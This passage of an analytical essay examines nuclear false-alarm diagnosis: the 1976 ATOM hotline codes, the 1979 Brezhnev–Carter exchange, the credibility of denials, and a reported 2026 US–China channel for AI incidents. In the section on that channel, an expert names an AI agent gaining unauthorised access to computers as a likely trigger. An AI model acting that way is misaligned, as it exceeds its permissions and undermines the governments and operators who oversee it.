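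An enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by jamming the sensors just before a real attack, expecting the victim to hold fire. The enemy's gain would depend on what the victim lost by waiting, so the rule is reasonable for a country whose forces can survive an attack and much riskier for one whose forces cannot. Officers would also need to define in advance what counts as grounds for suspicion, since almost any odd reading could be interference.

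### Asking the other side

A government that has not attacked knows this even when the other side's sensors cannot show it, and it can say so. The Soviet Union and the United States tried to make use of this in a September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The agreement came out of the strategic arms limitation talks, where one working group dealt with how to exchange information after a nuclear incident, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

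In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a protocol that set out six short messages for the hotline, which then worked by teletype. Each message consisted of the code word ATOM and a number, and both sides held the full text of each message beforehand. The protocol apparently stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013 (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Its text is attached to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977).

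| Message | Situation | Asks for urgent clarification? |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation | No |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Yes |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications | Yes |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch without a nuclear weapon may take a missile beyond national territory | No |
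| ATOM 555 | The sender might misinterpret the other side's actions after an unexplained nuclear incident | Yes |
| ATOM 666 | The other side might misinterpret the sender's actions after an unexplained nuclear incident | No |

A government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to send appropriate information urgently. ATOM 333 is the most relevant to diagnosis, because it let one side ask about interference before deciding that the other had caused it. In a solar storm like that of May 1967, Moscow might have replied that its own radars were also affected, which would have suggested that the sun was the cause.

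The codes were meant to save time. The Department of Defense estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message had previously taken about ten minutes. If a president in Blair's sequence approved a question at minute 10, it would arrive by minute 15, and even if Moscow answered at once, the translation would not be ready until minute 25. By then American missiles might already be leaving their silos. A code could go faster, but none of the six meant "we have launched nothing", so the most important reply would still have needed ordinary text.

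There is also a reason not to ask. A message about interference tells a suspected attacker that the jamming is working.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of launches of long-range missiles and reaffirmed their obligations under the 1971 agreement (Federation of American Scientists, 1988). Advance notice avoids the translation delay and would help in a case like March 1980, when a real Soviet training launch caused the alarm, but it cannot help when a faulty computer reports missiles that do not exist.

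### Brezhnev's complaint

Five days after the false alarm of 9 November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a secret message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, he was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time. Senator Hart later raised the same concern with NORAD about the president and the defense secretary. NORAD's officers replied that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

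The American reply, based on a Pentagon draft, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the draft "kindergarten stuff" and gratuitously insulting. He wrote that the Soviet Union could hardly be blamed for worrying, since false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and that complacency about them disturbed him. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the question.

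A State Department official delivered the reply on 4 December, twenty days after Brezhnev's message. The Soviet embassy answered on 19 December that the reply was unsatisfactory and that "profound and natural concern" had prompted the complaint.

By then Washington had already given its NATO allies an account of the cause. The National Security Archive considers that briefing reasonably accurate about the test data, though Sagan found that it gave a false reason for launching the fighters. The officials wanted to stop Moscow from casting doubt on American nuclear control while NATO was debating new missiles in Europe. The two governments ended up arguing about tone. A fuller and friendlier explanation would have had few drawbacks and might have made Moscow more willing to believe the next one.

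The following June, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin asked Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, about the new alarms. Muskie said that "the interposition of human judgment" meant there was no danger of war.

### Can a denial be believed?

A denial by itself is weak evidence because an attacker would probably deny the attack too. Suppose an innocent government always denies it and an attacking one denies it nine times in ten. In the crisis example, a denial would then lower the chance of attack after a confirmed warning only from 64% to 62%.

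A government's statement is worth much more if it includes details that officers can check. If Moscow had said in March 1980 that its missiles would land in Kamchatka, NORAD could have compared this with the missiles' tracks. But when there has been no launch, a government has little to show. It can keep its bombers on the ground and its leaders in view, but the other side may not have time to look, and missiles in silos look the same whether or not someone is about to fire them.

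A denial can also be honest but wrong. A government may not know that one of its own units or hackers has acted without permission, and if a third country is spoofing the sensors, the accused government cannot explain the data. Direct contact is more useful for gathering facts to compare with other evidence than for reassurance.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not specify in its announcement when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would share.

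Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

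It is unclear whether a strange missile warning would qualify for a channel reserved for AI incidents. Officers might not know for weeks that an AI system had caused the warning, so the channel could be unavailable when they most needed it. A rule that let either side report suspected interference, whatever the cause, would avoid this.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected the wider dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In his account of the meeting, Bessent discussed human control but did not say whether the channel was working.

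### Human control without diagnosis

Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying more generally that the countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". The agreement Bessent described is broader than the two countries' 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. But this is one official's description in a television interview, and the quoted Chinese account does not mention military decisions.

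Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. Trump said the three countries were well placed to discuss lowering the risk of nuclear use, and Xi repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that analysts expected no major agreement.

Neither these statements nor the UN resolution of December 2025 would require anyone to establish the cause of a warning before acting, or to tell another government what went wrong.

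Human control alone would not have prevented the engine starts of June 1980, because an officer ordered them as his instructions required. He needed permission to wait and a reliable way to check the data. The 1976 protocol came closer to providing such a check, since it obliged each government to supply information when the other reported interference with its warning systems. The White House sentence announcing the US–China channel mentions no such duty.
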